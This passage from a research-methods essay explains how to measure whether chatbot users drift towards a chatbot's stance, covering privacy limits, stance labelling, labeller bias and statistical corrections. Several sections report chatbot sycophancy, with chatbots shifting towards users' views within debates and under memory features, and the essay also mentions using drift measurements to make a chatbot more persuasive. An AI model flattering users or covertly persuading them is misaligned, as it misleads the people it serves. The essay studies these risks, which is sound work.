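Even the "high" setting gives weak privacy by the formal standard, since a factor of 148 could take an observer from 50% to over 99% sure. It also produced only 300 clusters, compared with about 3,700 at the "very low" setting. Liu and colleagues suspect that their clustering method leaves out certain kinds of conversation as privacy tightens, but they could not tell which. Conversations about rare political subjects would be obvious candidates.

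The surviving summaries are often vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". If "rent control" were not among the 200 keywords, conversations about it might end up under a topic such as housing or economics, and analysts would be unable to tell which way users moved on it. Language models that compared the two kinds of summary preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

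The formal limits describe the worst case, and real attacks may do much less damage. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε at 25, where the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. With Claude models, 48% of the attack's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen it was 100%.

Urania is also used outside the laboratory. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to people's requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The researchers could not view the images or conversations. Urania is much better suited to the paper's broad questions about types of use than to questions about small changes in opinion.

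Another gap in Urania's guarantee is that it protects only a single conversation. Somebody who argues with a chatbot about rent control every week leaves dozens, which together can reveal far more than one. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) addresses this by adding up everything a user contributes and capping the total before releasing anything. A study of drift over many sessions would need this kind of protection.

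### Noise in a small group

The accuracy lost by protecting whole users is easy to calculate for simple counts. Suppose an analyst divides users by topic and by whether they moved towards the chatbot's stance, away from it or not at all. Each combination is a cell, and a user may count in up to 20 cells, one per topic. The total privacy budget is 1.

Removing one user could change 20 counts at once, so each count gets only a twentieth of the budget. The method that Liu and colleagues use for counts draws its noise from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, called the Laplace distribution. Its standard deviation is approximately √2 times the number of cells per user, divided by the budget:

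√2 × 20 ÷ 1 ≈ 28

Suppose 200 users stated a view on rent control twice and 10 of them moved towards the chatbot. Noise of 28 is tolerable on the 200, which might come out as 172 or 228, but it is nearly three times the size of the 10, which might come out as 38 or −18. The number who moved towards the chatbot minus the number who moved away is even noisier, with a standard deviation of about 40.

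A larger group would help. If 5% of users moved, the analyst would need about 2,800 users on the topic before the noise was only a fifth of the number who moved. Alternatively, the analyst could ignore topics and count each user once, according to whether they moved towards the chatbot on balance, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4. So an analyst can measure drift across a whole user base under differential privacy, provided the labels are right. It is much harder to find out which subjects the drift concerns, which somebody would need to know to investigate it.

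### Opinions as sensitive data

European law gives special protection to the kind of information a stance labeller produces. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent, and research or statistics where EU or national law provides for it and there are suitable safeguards. Article 9 also covers health data, so it probably protects a user's view about their blood pressure tablets too.

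The protection also covers opinions that people have not declared. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a label such as "opposes rent control" can be sensitive even if the labeller inferred it from hints in a request for help with a letter.

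The GDPR does not apply to results that are truly anonymous. But software must process conversations from identifiable accounts to produce them, and the company will probably need a legal basis for that processing even if no employee sees a label. Storing the labels to compare a user's opinions across sessions would be harder to justify, since it would create a lasting record of what each person seems to think.

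Inferred opinions are also more likely than declared ones to be misattributed. If a labeller mistakes a student's class essay for the student's own view, the company records a political opinion that the student never held and doesn't know is on file. This error matters little in a published total, but in a record attached to an account, it could embarrass the student if it leaked or draw a government's attention to the student if the government obtained it.

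Grouping conversations does not remove every privacy risk. A published cluster describing users from one small religious congregation who had come to doubt a particular teaching would expose the members without naming them. Anthropic counts this kind of disclosure as a privacy harm. Its tests for anonymity, which draw on British and draft EU guidance, check whether the data supports a specific conclusion about an individual. They also account for how sensitive the subject is. Narrowing a cluster to 20 people matters less if the subject is swimming than if it is ending a relationship, and political or religious doubt surely belongs with the more sensitive subjects.

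### Using the measurements to persuade

Someone could also use a tool that measures stance drift to make a chatbot more persuasive. Suppose a company finds that one version of its chatbot shifts 3% of users towards its position on rent control and another shifts 6%. A safety team would want to know what was wrong with the second version, but a landlords' association might want to pay to use it. If the results also showed which arguments worked on which kinds of user, they would amount to instructions for targeted persuasion.

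None of this requires a privacy breach. Differential privacy limits what people can learn about an individual so that they can safely learn about groups, and a persuader needs facts about groups. Anthropic likewise does not treat findings about large anonymous groups as privacy harms, and leaves concerns about group privacy to be handled when each study is designed and approved. This rule is sensible for most research, including Anthropic's own work on conversations that may disempower users, but it makes the choice of who approves a study of persuasion very important.

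A company could commit in advance to publishing overall rates of drift without ranking the arguments that produced them, and could forbid its engineers from training a chatbot to increase the rate. Tamkin and colleagues describe strict access controls for Clio and say that it does not support analysis by location, a restriction that would make it harder to target the voters of one district. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps its own rules. Anthropic's description of the attackers it guards against covers outsiders who work from published results, and explicitly excludes its internal use of the tool. Someone inside the company who wanted to persuade users would have an advantage over those outsiders, because they could change what the chatbot says.

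## Labelling the position a user expresses in a message

A stance labeller classifies the writer of a message as for, against or undecided on a given question, or classifies the message as containing no stance on it. Good language models now rarely mistake support for opposition. They are much worse at telling a weak or mixed position from no position. Chatbot logs also contain many messages that seem to state a view the user doesn't hold.

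Most studies merge "undecided" and "no stance" into a single "neutral" label. This does little harm when counting supporters, but it is a poor choice for studying drift. Suppose two users start with "rent control is a bad idea". One ends with "maybe it works in some places", and the other with "thanks, now I need a soup recipe". Only the first has changed position, but labelling both closing messages "neutral" makes both users appear to have moved halfway to the chatbot's position.

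### From tweets to conversations

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes the data for SemEval-2016 Task 6, a competition to label the stance of tweets on five targets, including Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017) calls it the first such competition for tweets. A tweet could express a stance on a target without naming it. In one example from *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as against Donald Trump.

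At least eight people labelled most of the tweets, and on average 73% of a tweet's labellers chose the most common answer. The organisers set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of labellers agreed. On the remaining, easier tweets, the best of 19 teams scored 67.8 out of 100 on the F-score, which penalises both missed cases and false positives. A simpler system that the organisers built scored 70.3.

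Those systems had to learn from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a current language model needs only written instructions. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested several models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. GPT-5.6 matched the human label on 79% of the texts and 75% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 75% and 73%. Two cheaper models matched it on only 55% and 58% of the conversations. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

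GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the conversations, of which 620 involved "neutral" and only 35 confused "for" with "against". Errors involving "neutral" make drift harder to detect, because a user who softens their view slightly usually moves between a position and something close to neutral. GPT-5.6 also did worse in longer conversations, with an F-score of 80 for two turns and 68 for six or more.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports the closest test of this task. It used a model to label changes of stance in conversations between people and a chatbot, and the model's labels matched a researcher's on 90.3% of the human turns. That is encouraging, but only one person supplied the comparison labels. The options were "agree", "disagree" and "same", and if "same" was the right label for most turns, a labeller that always answered "same" would also have scored well.

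### A labelling rule for rent control

Vague instructions cause a lot of apparent labelling error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 political texts using a rule from a published study, then labelled them again using a rewritten rule with clearer definitions and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that gain could have come from seeing the texts twice, but most of the recent language models, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed better with the humans under the new rule. Agreement with the humans fell for two small, older models, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions as well.

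For the rent control conversation, the analyst first has to write the question as a full claim, such as "Rent control can work in some cities", because the bare topic "rent control" would blur the difference between calling it good policy and accepting that it can work in some cities. Claims are harder to label than bare topics, however. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6's F-score was 71 on claims and 78 on noun phrases. An analyst who cares about both claims should label each message once for each claim.

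The rule should also set how much the labeller may infer. The 2016 competition accepted indirect evidence, so a complaint about greedy landlords might have counted as support for rent control. For detecting drift, requiring the message itself to address the claim is safer, though this will miss some real positions.

Models are better at identifying which side a text takes than how firmly it takes that side. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures political slant in text that chatbots write for users, labelled replies on a five-level scale. The model it used for labelling almost never mistook a "pro" reply for a "con" one, and most of its errors were confusing "only" one-sided replies with "mostly" one-sided ones. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had three models and three people score 100 chatbot replies from −3 to +3. The models' average scores had a correlation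 of 0.63 with the people's, so they account for about 40% of the variation in the human scores.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that models also tend to cluster their scores on a few numbers. The paper's remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 60% to a score of 2 and 40% to a score of 3, the analyst records 2.4. Giving an example for each level also helps. For the narrow claim, "it never works anywhere" could illustrate strong disagreement, "I doubt it works anywhere" disagreement, and "maybe it works in some places" undecided.

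A labeller that sees only "it works in some places" can't tell what "it" refers to, but adding the whole conversation can make its labels less accurate. Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All or None*, compared labelling with and without earlier messages on English social media threads. One small model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 56% right from the final message alone and 50% with the full thread. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 41% to 51% with the full thread. Both did better, at 61% and 54%, when the researchers' software worked backwards through the thread and kept an earlier turn only if it made the model more certain of its answer. Irrelevant text may affect stronger models less, but it is worth testing this before giving a model an entire chat history.

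The labeller should not normally see the chatbot's replies. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) gave models background text about the target from Wikipedia or a web search, and their labels tended to get worse because they picked up the stance and tone of the added text. A chatbot's reply is also text about the target, and it is usually more opinionated than a Wikipedia article. If the reply shifts the label of the user's next message towards the chatbot's stance, the labels will show drift even when the user's position hasn't changed. For the same reason, the labeller shouldn't know whether a message came before or after the reply. The analyst can shuffle the messages and submit them one at a time.

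Hiding the replies has a cost, since "you're right" means little without them. One solution is to flag such messages and handle them separately. The finished rule might then look like this:

- Label the user's own position on the claim "Rent control can work in some cities".
- Answer "for", "against", "undecided" or "no stance". Use "undecided" only if the user is weighing the claim. If the message doesn't address it, answer "no stance".
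- Use the user's earlier messages only to work out what this message refers to and whose view it gives.
- If the user is quoting, pasting, drafting for someone else or playing a part, answer "no stance" unless they add a view of their own.
- If the user only agrees with the chatbot and doesn't restate a position, answer "no stance" and add the flag "bare agreement".

The third instruction follows the wording that Li and colleagues gave their models. Even with this instruction, the user's first position could influence the label of a later message and hide a real change in position. A cautious analyst could use two passes. The first would use the earlier messages to decide whose view the message expresses, and the second would label that view, without the earlier messages where possible.

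### Messages that mislead labellers

All but the last of the invented messages below contain strong words about rent control. The last column applies the rule above.

| Type | Message | Tempting label | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for someone else | "Write a speech for my boss saying rent control fails everywhere." | Against | No stance |
| Role-play | "You're the mayor and I'm a tenant. Rent caps work, you coward!" | For | No stance |
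| Devil's advocacy | "OK, but rent control has never worked anywhere. Answer that." | Against | No stance, if the user has said they are practising for a debate |
| Pasted document | "Summarise this: 'No city has ever made rent control work…'" | Against | No stance |
| Leading question | "Why does rent control fail in every city that tries it?" | No stance | Against, flagged as implied |
| Sarcasm | "Sure, rent caps work brilliantly. That's why nobody can find a flat in any city that has one." | For | Against |
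| Agreement to move on | "You're right. Anyway, can you fix my CV?" | For | No stance, flagged as bare agreement |

Drafts and pasted documents are probably the biggest problem in practice, since Zu found that people who bring politics to a chatbot mostly want information or help with a text. Rules borrowed from social media research can make the problem worse. Labellers in the 2016 competition had to treat a stance echoed in a tweet, for example by quoting or retweeting, as the tweeter's own. That is reasonable on Twitter, where people often repost what they agree with, but a chatbot user may paste in an article only because it is long and they want a summary.

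Models can confuse quoting a view with holding it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that when a message repeats a hateful or false claim in order to rebut it, models sometimes label the message itself hateful or false. Explaining the distinction in the instructions reduced these errors. The models studied are old, but the explanation takes only one extra sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out.

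Sarcasm is difficult for a related reason. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that a text's sentiment affected the stance models assigned to it, and sarcastic messages use cheerful words to condemn something. The clue that a user is role-playing or playing devil's advocate is often outside the message being labelled. For example, a user may mention an upcoming debate and then argue their assigned side for the next 20 messages without mentioning the debate again.

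Labelling the stance in a leading question requires judgement. "Why does rent control fail in every city that tries it?" assumes that rent control fails, which suggests that the user believes this, but they may have copied the question from an exam paper. If labellers flag such stances as implied, the analyst can repeat the analysis without them and see whether the result changes.

A user who writes "you're right" may mean it or may just want to move on to another task. An abrupt change of subject can suggest the latter, but people also change the subject after they have been convinced. The labeller can therefore record only that the user expressed agreement, not whether they believe it.

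### Checking the labels

The usual way to check a model's labels is to have people label a sample of the same messages and compare the results. They should work separately, without seeing the model's labels, and the analyst should measure how well they agree with each other before counting their differences from the model as model errors.

Raw percentage agreement is misleading when stances are rare. If two labellers each mark a random 10% of messages as containing a stance, they will agree on about 82% of messages by chance. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, the scale used in discussing the rent control rule, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In four of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated from published political science studies, the human coders agreed more than 85% of the time but had an alpha below 0.45, because few texts belonged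 to the category they were looking for.

Across the 14 tasks, 12 of the 13 models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. In the seven easier tasks, alpha averaged 0.61 between humans and, depending on the model, 0.47 to 0.64 between these models and the humans. In the seven harder tasks, the averages were 0.28 between humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and humans. The human coders had no training or practice round, so well-trained coders might have done better than the models. Models and humans also tended to disagree on the same texts, which suggests that many of those texts were unclear.

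Human labels contain plain mistakes too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 arguments about the minimum wage on which the best models had disagreed with the human labels, and found that a significant share of the supposed model errors were mistakes by the human annotators.

An overall total can also be right when many of the labels behind it are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used a small model called Zephyr to label tweets as hateful or not. Zephyr put the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%, which was exactly correct, but only because two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. An analyst should therefore report the error rate for each label, separately for messages before and after the chatbot's reply, because a change in error rates could be mistaken for drift.

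Using a second language model as the checker is cheaper than using a person and keeps people from reading private messages, but two models often make the same mistake. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two stance labellers each got 8% of messages wrong and their errors overlapped to the same degree, both would be wrong on about 5% of messages, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

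Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, because errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models, so better labellers may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

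Disagreement between models is still useful. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending the texts that models label differently to humans first, because these texts expose gaps in the labelling rule. But reviewing only these texts would miss a pasted article that every model labels as the user's own opinion. Humans should also check a random sample of the messages on which the models agree, oversampling those labelled as containing a stance, because these are rare and the whole measurement depends on them. Analysts who work through Clio can do these checks only on public or donated logs.

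### Political bias in the labeller

Many language models lean left when they answer political questionnaires, and this leaning may bias how they interpret other people's opinions. The evidence is mixed, partly because most experiments assign the model a political identity instead of testing its default leaning.

Giving a model a political identity can affect its labels. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to identify hate speech, and two of the larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their persona's own side. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), personas substantially changed the larger models' questionnaire answers but were only one of several modest influences on the same models' hate speech labels. When the task was to judge whether sentiment towards a topic was positive or negative, ideological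 personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. The errors varied by topic and did not consistently favour one side.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of news articles without relying on personas. On strongly partisan topics, an article's sentiment was related to its perceived ideology in the same direction in both sets of labels, but labels from models without task-specific training exaggerated the size of the relationship. A drift study that used such labels might correctly identify the direction of drift but misestimate its size.

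There is better evidence that models make assumptions about who is speaking. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and attached different party names to the same words. Attributing a statement to the Greens made models 46 percentage points more likely to label it positive, compared with 22 points for human coders in an earlier experiment. The models' shift was 14 points under a more conservative calculation. Naming a far-right party shifted the labels in the opposite direction. Naming centrist parties also changed the models' labels, though it had not changed those of the human coders.

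Writing style can have a similar effect. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana, and African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, though most of the dialect effects were small. Both studies used models that are now old. Similar errors could affect the labelling of chatbot logs. For example, a model might label an undecided message "against" because the user says they are a landlord.

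Some models also label too many people as neutral. Humans had labelled 67.5% of a set of 280 tweets about abortion as opposed, but the three small models that Kotte tested labelled only 28% to 44% that way. Rewording the instructions didn't fix this, and the best result from any version was 54%. If a user moved from firm opposition to real indecision, a labeller like this might call both messages neutral and miss the change.

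An analyst can test for these biases before labelling the log. To test for political leaning, they could write an opposing version of each message in a test set, turning "it never works anywhere" into "it works everywhere", and compare the error rates on the two sides. To test for assumptions about the speaker, they could add "I'm a landlord" to one copy of a message and "I'm a tenant" to another, and count how often the label changes.

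## Measuring movement towards the chatbot within one conversation

After a labeller places a user's messages on a scale, an analyst can calculate drift by subtraction, but the chatbot often accounts for much of the movement, and labelling errors are a worse problem. If few users really change position, most of the apparent changes in the data will be labelling errors. An analyst can therefore estimate how many users changed more reliably than which ones did.

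### Who closed the gap

Suppose the scale runs from −1 (firmly against the claim) to 1 (firmly for it). Let s0 be the user's first stance and s1 their later one, and let m0 and m1 be the chatbot's. The gap starts at |s0 − m0| and ends at |s1 − m1|, where the bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. The amount by which it closes has two parts:

user's part = |s0 − m0| − |s1 − m0|

chatbot's part = |s1 − m0| − |s1 − m1|

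The user's part is how much closer the user came to the chatbot's original position. The chatbot's part is the rest.

Suppose the rent control user starts at −0.6 and ends at −0.4, while the chatbot starts at 0.4 and ends at −0.2. The gap between them shrinks by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2. The user ends 0.8 away from the chatbot's starting position, so the user closed 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 of the gap and the chatbot closed the other 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An analyst who attributed the whole change to the user would overstate the user's drift fourfold.

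The formula can miss a user's movement when the user overshoots the chatbot's position. If a user moves from 0.2 to 0.6 and the chatbot stays at 0.4, the distance is 0.2 both times and the user's part is zero, although the user moved towards the chatbot and then past it. The same problem occurs in speech research. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's pitch and pace, and researchers often measure this by checking whether the distance between them shrinks. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019), in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*, point out that this measure misses anyone who overshoots. Recording the user's own movement (here +0.4) next to the change in the gap helps catch these cases.

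If the user and chatbot swap sides, the split also depends on whose move the analyst counts first. Such swaps seem rare, occurring in 8 of 166 conversations in *Beyond One-Way Influence*.

### Chatbots that give way

That experiment measured whether the participants and the chatbot changed their positions. It involved 266 people and 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue against each participant's initial view. One group debated a standard chatbot for at least ten minutes, and another debated a chatbot that had their personal details and opinions. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. Participants rated their agreement with the claim before and after. The researchers also had the chatbot rate its agreement at the end, based on the conversation.

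| Group | Average change in participants (5-point scale) | Average change in chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots didn't change participants' ratings significantly more than the control statement did. But the gap between participant and chatbot roughly halved in both chatbot groups, from 3.46 to 1.71 points in the standard group. In conversations where the two converged, the chatbot moved further in 62% of standard conversations and 64% of personalised ones, and the participant moved further in only about 30%. An analyst who attributed every shrinking gap to user drift would have been wrong about most of these conversations.

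The control group's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 without any chatbot. The statement may have persuaded some of its readers, but people also answer the same question a little differently the second time. The averages ignore direction, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot counts the same as one who moved towards it.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tested 13 chatbots on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, with five turns per conversation. A language model played the users and kept to an assigned side, so the users could not drift. Another part of the study used a model to judge the chatbot's position after every turn in a sample of 289 conversations. The chatbot kept the same position throughout in 31.5% of them. In 44.0% of conversations where the simulated user took a side, the chatbot did not share that side at the start but did by the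 end.

Some simulated users asked for the chatbot's opinion, and its replies matched their side 22% of the time in the first turn and 71% in the fifth. Others argued their case without asking, and the figure rose from 41% to 78%.

Chatbots differ too much in sycophancy for a standard correction to work. In the debates, Llama 4 Maverick took whichever side the user took on 95% of topics, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 8%. Newer models have since replaced both and may behave differently. Even with the same chatbot and identical settings, the final verdicts agreed only 79% of the time when the researchers ran 148 conversations twice. The analyst needs to label what the chatbot said in each conversation, because its answer to a standard questionnaire may be quite different.

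A chatbot may also lean towards the user from its first reply. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students and gave it to several models as background. A summary of the user, like those stored by chatbot memory features, raised the rate of overly agreeable personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The two models tested on political explanations reflected users' views more closely only when they could infer those views accurately.

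If the chatbot already agrees with the user, the user has little or no room to move towards it. A log from a chatbot with a good memory could therefore show very little drift because the chatbot rarely disagrees with anyone. The chatbot could still be influencing users, since its agreement may make them more confident in what they already think.

### False change

Now suppose the chatbot's position is known and only the user's is in doubt. The labeller marks each user message "for" or "against" and gets 90% of them right. Its errors are independent, so a mistake on one message doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

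A user who never changes position will appear to change if the labeller gets exactly one of their two messages wrong. The chance of this is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

If 2% of 10,000 users really switch sides, the labels will look like this on average:

| | Labels differ | Labels match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really changed | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| Did not change | 1,764 | 8,036 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,928 | 8,072 | 10,000 |

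Of the 1,928 apparent changes, 164 (about 8.5%) come from users who changed their minds. An analyst who read a few of these conversations at random would therefore see mostly false positives. For even half of the apparent changes to be real, the labeller would have to be about 99% accurate.

Treating errors in the two labels as independent is a simplification. If a labeller consistently misreads a user's dialect, it may mislabel both messages in the same way, which produces no false change. Adding labels such as "undecided" usually increases false changes, because there are more ways for two labels to differ.

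### Apparent convergence when nobody moves

Analysts have a good reason to look only at users who start out disagreeing with the chatbot, since those users can move towards its position. But in that group, false changes in stance all go towards the chatbot, so they don't cancel out as they might if they went in both directions.

Suppose a chatbot that supports rent control talks to 500 supporters and 500 opponents, none of whom changes position. With the same 90% accurate labeller, the group first labelled "against" contains 450 real opponents and 50 misread supporters. On the second message, the labeller wrongly marks 45 of these opponents as "for" and correctly marks 45 of these supporters as "for". So 90 of the 500, or 18%, seem to have moved towards the chatbot's view. None can seem to have moved away from it, because all 500 were already labelled "against".

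This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual first measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Sanker and Cohen Priva found that it looks like real convergence on distance-based measures. They also found that when two speakers start close together, there is so little room to converge that random variation tends to look like divergence. An analyst could easily conclude that chatbots win over users who disagree with them and put off users who agree, when neither group's views have changed.

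The same thing can happen without any labelling error. People may start a conversation about their rent when they are at their angriest and calm down by the fourth message. If the chatbot takes a moderate position, as chatbots often do, calming down looks like moving towards that position.

### Counting moves in both directions

The easiest remedy is to include all users, even those who agreed with the chatbot at first, and count moves away from it as well as towards it. In the example above, 90 users also seem to move from "for" to "against", so the net movement is correctly zero.

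The comparison should use numbers of users, not percentages. If there were 900 opponents and 100 supporters, the errors would still produce 90 apparent moves each way. Those moves would be 11% of the users first labelled "against" but 50% of those first labelled "for", so comparing percentages would make it look as if the chatbot was driving its supporters away.

Sanker and Cohen Priva propose a different remedy, which is to predict each speaker's behaviour from both their own usual behaviour and their partner's. If the partner's behaviour improves the prediction, the speaker has probably converged. They tested this on recorded telephone calls between randomly paired people. For chatbot logs, the analyst would predict the user's later stance from the user's first stance and the chatbot's.

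Sycophancy can make this method show influence where there is none. In the earlier example of 500 supporters and 500 opponents who never change, suppose the chatbot takes the user's real side 80% of the time. Of the users first labelled "against", 130 will be talking to a supportive chatbot, and 35% of them will later be labelled "for", compared with only 12% of the 370 talking to an opposed chatbot. This difference arises because the chatbot tends to side with supporters whom the labeller mistook for opponents, so its stance helps to predict their next label without having influenced them. The telephone study avoided this problem because its partners were strangers and the researchers measured each one's usual speech in other calls.

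Counting moves still works here. The 35% and the 12% each represent 45 users, who moved towards a supportive chatbot in the first case and away from an opposed one in the second.

But counting fails if the labeller's error rate changes during the conversation. Suppose 1,000 users oppose rent control throughout, and the labeller mistakes 5% of their first messages for support and 15% of their last, perhaps because people are more polite by then. The number labelled "for" will rise from 50 to 150. If the chatbot supports rent control, this looks like a net movement of 100 users towards it, although nobody changed their mind. The error can only be detected by measuring the labeller's error rate separately for early and late messages.

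### Labelling more than once

If the errors were independent, labelling each message three times and taking the majority label would raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. The rate of false changes would fall from 18% to about 5%, and about a quarter of the apparent changes would be real.

The errors usually aren't independent, because a message that confuses a labeller once tends to confuse it again. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, the judging model gave the same verdict on 92% of conversations after the researchers rewrote its instructions. Repeating the labelling can average out disagreements like the other 8%, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Using three different models helps less than one might hope, for the reasons Hossain and colleagues found.

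Labelling a second message from the same user is more useful than labelling the first one again, because the labeller has new text to judge. But most users in public logs state a position at most once.

Another option is to show the labeller both messages together, in random order, and ask whether they express the same position and, if not, which is more favourable. The labeller then makes one judgement about change instead of two whose errors add up.

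### Correcting the total with human labels

Reporting a labeller's accuracy isn't enough to make a result trustworthy. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate and used them as if they were perfect. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

Researchers can correct a total based on a model's labels by having people label a random sample of the same conversations and adjusting for the difference between the two sets of labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assuming anything about the model.

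Suppose people check 500 of the 10,000 users in the table and find that 10, or 2.0%, really changed. The model had flagged 97 of the same 500, or 19.4%, so it overstates change by 17.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's figure for the whole log, 19.3%, gives 1.9%, which is close to the true rate.

Unfortunately, the typical error of that estimate is about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate itself. The 500 human labels alone would have had a typical error of 0.6 points. So bringing in the model's labels made the result worse. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of the original method when the predictions are inaccurate, and solves it by giving the model's labels a weight, λ (lambda). As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets it out, the estimate is

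λ × (average model label among unchecked users) + average of (human label − λ × model label) among checked users

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model is biased, so the analyst can choose the value that gives the smallest error.

In this example the best λ is about 0.08. At that weight, the model's labels for the whole log improve the estimate as much as roughly 25 extra human checks would. If we were estimating how many users support rent control, and half of them did, equally accurate labels would help as much as nearly 800 extra checks. A model good enough to measure opinion can therefore be almost useless for measuring changes of opinion, because real changes are much rarer than its mistakes.

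Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, lets the analyst check some kinds of user more often than others, as long as every user has a known chance of selection above zero. The analyst could check 250 of the 1,928 users whom the model flagged and 250 of the rest. Each checked user would then represent about 8 users if flagged and 32 if unflagged. This would reduce the typical error from 0.6 to about 0.5 points. But the unflagged sample would contain only about one user who had really changed, so the estimate of missed changes would depend heavily on whether the sample happened to include that user.

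*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four collections of short texts. On average, both did better than human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on one collection it did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers could not work out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than about 200 human labels. The paper did not test measuring changes between two messages, which would probably need more labels.

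Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the human checkers were 97% accurate on each message and labeled the two messages separately, they would produce a false change for about 6% of steady users, and the "corrected" estimate would be 7.6% when the true rate was 2%. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses this by having an expert decide the correct labels for a random subset of the human-labeled cases, then using that subset to correct the rest. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. For drift, having the checkers compare each user's two messages directly would probably help more.

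All of these corrections apply to totals. An analyst can use them to estimate that about 200 of 10,000 users changed position, but not to identify which of the 1,928 flagged users did.

### Finding the turn where someone was persuaded

An analyst may also want to know when a user moved, to see which of the chatbot's replies came just before. In the turn-by-turn labels from *Beyond One-Way Influence*, participants' changes in stance became rarer as the debate went on. Yet their final ratings had hardly moved compared with the control group's. Some participants may have softened and then returned to their original view. Others may never have changed, since some of the labelled changes were probably errors.

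More messages also mean more chances for labelling errors. With a 90% accurate two-way labeller, a user who states the same position six times has a 47% chance of getting at least one label that differs from the others. An analyst who searches conversations of this length for any sign of movement will find it in about half of the users who never moved. The analyst should decide beforehand which two messages to compare. The most sensible choice is the user's last stated stance before the chatbot's first argument and their last one in the conversation.

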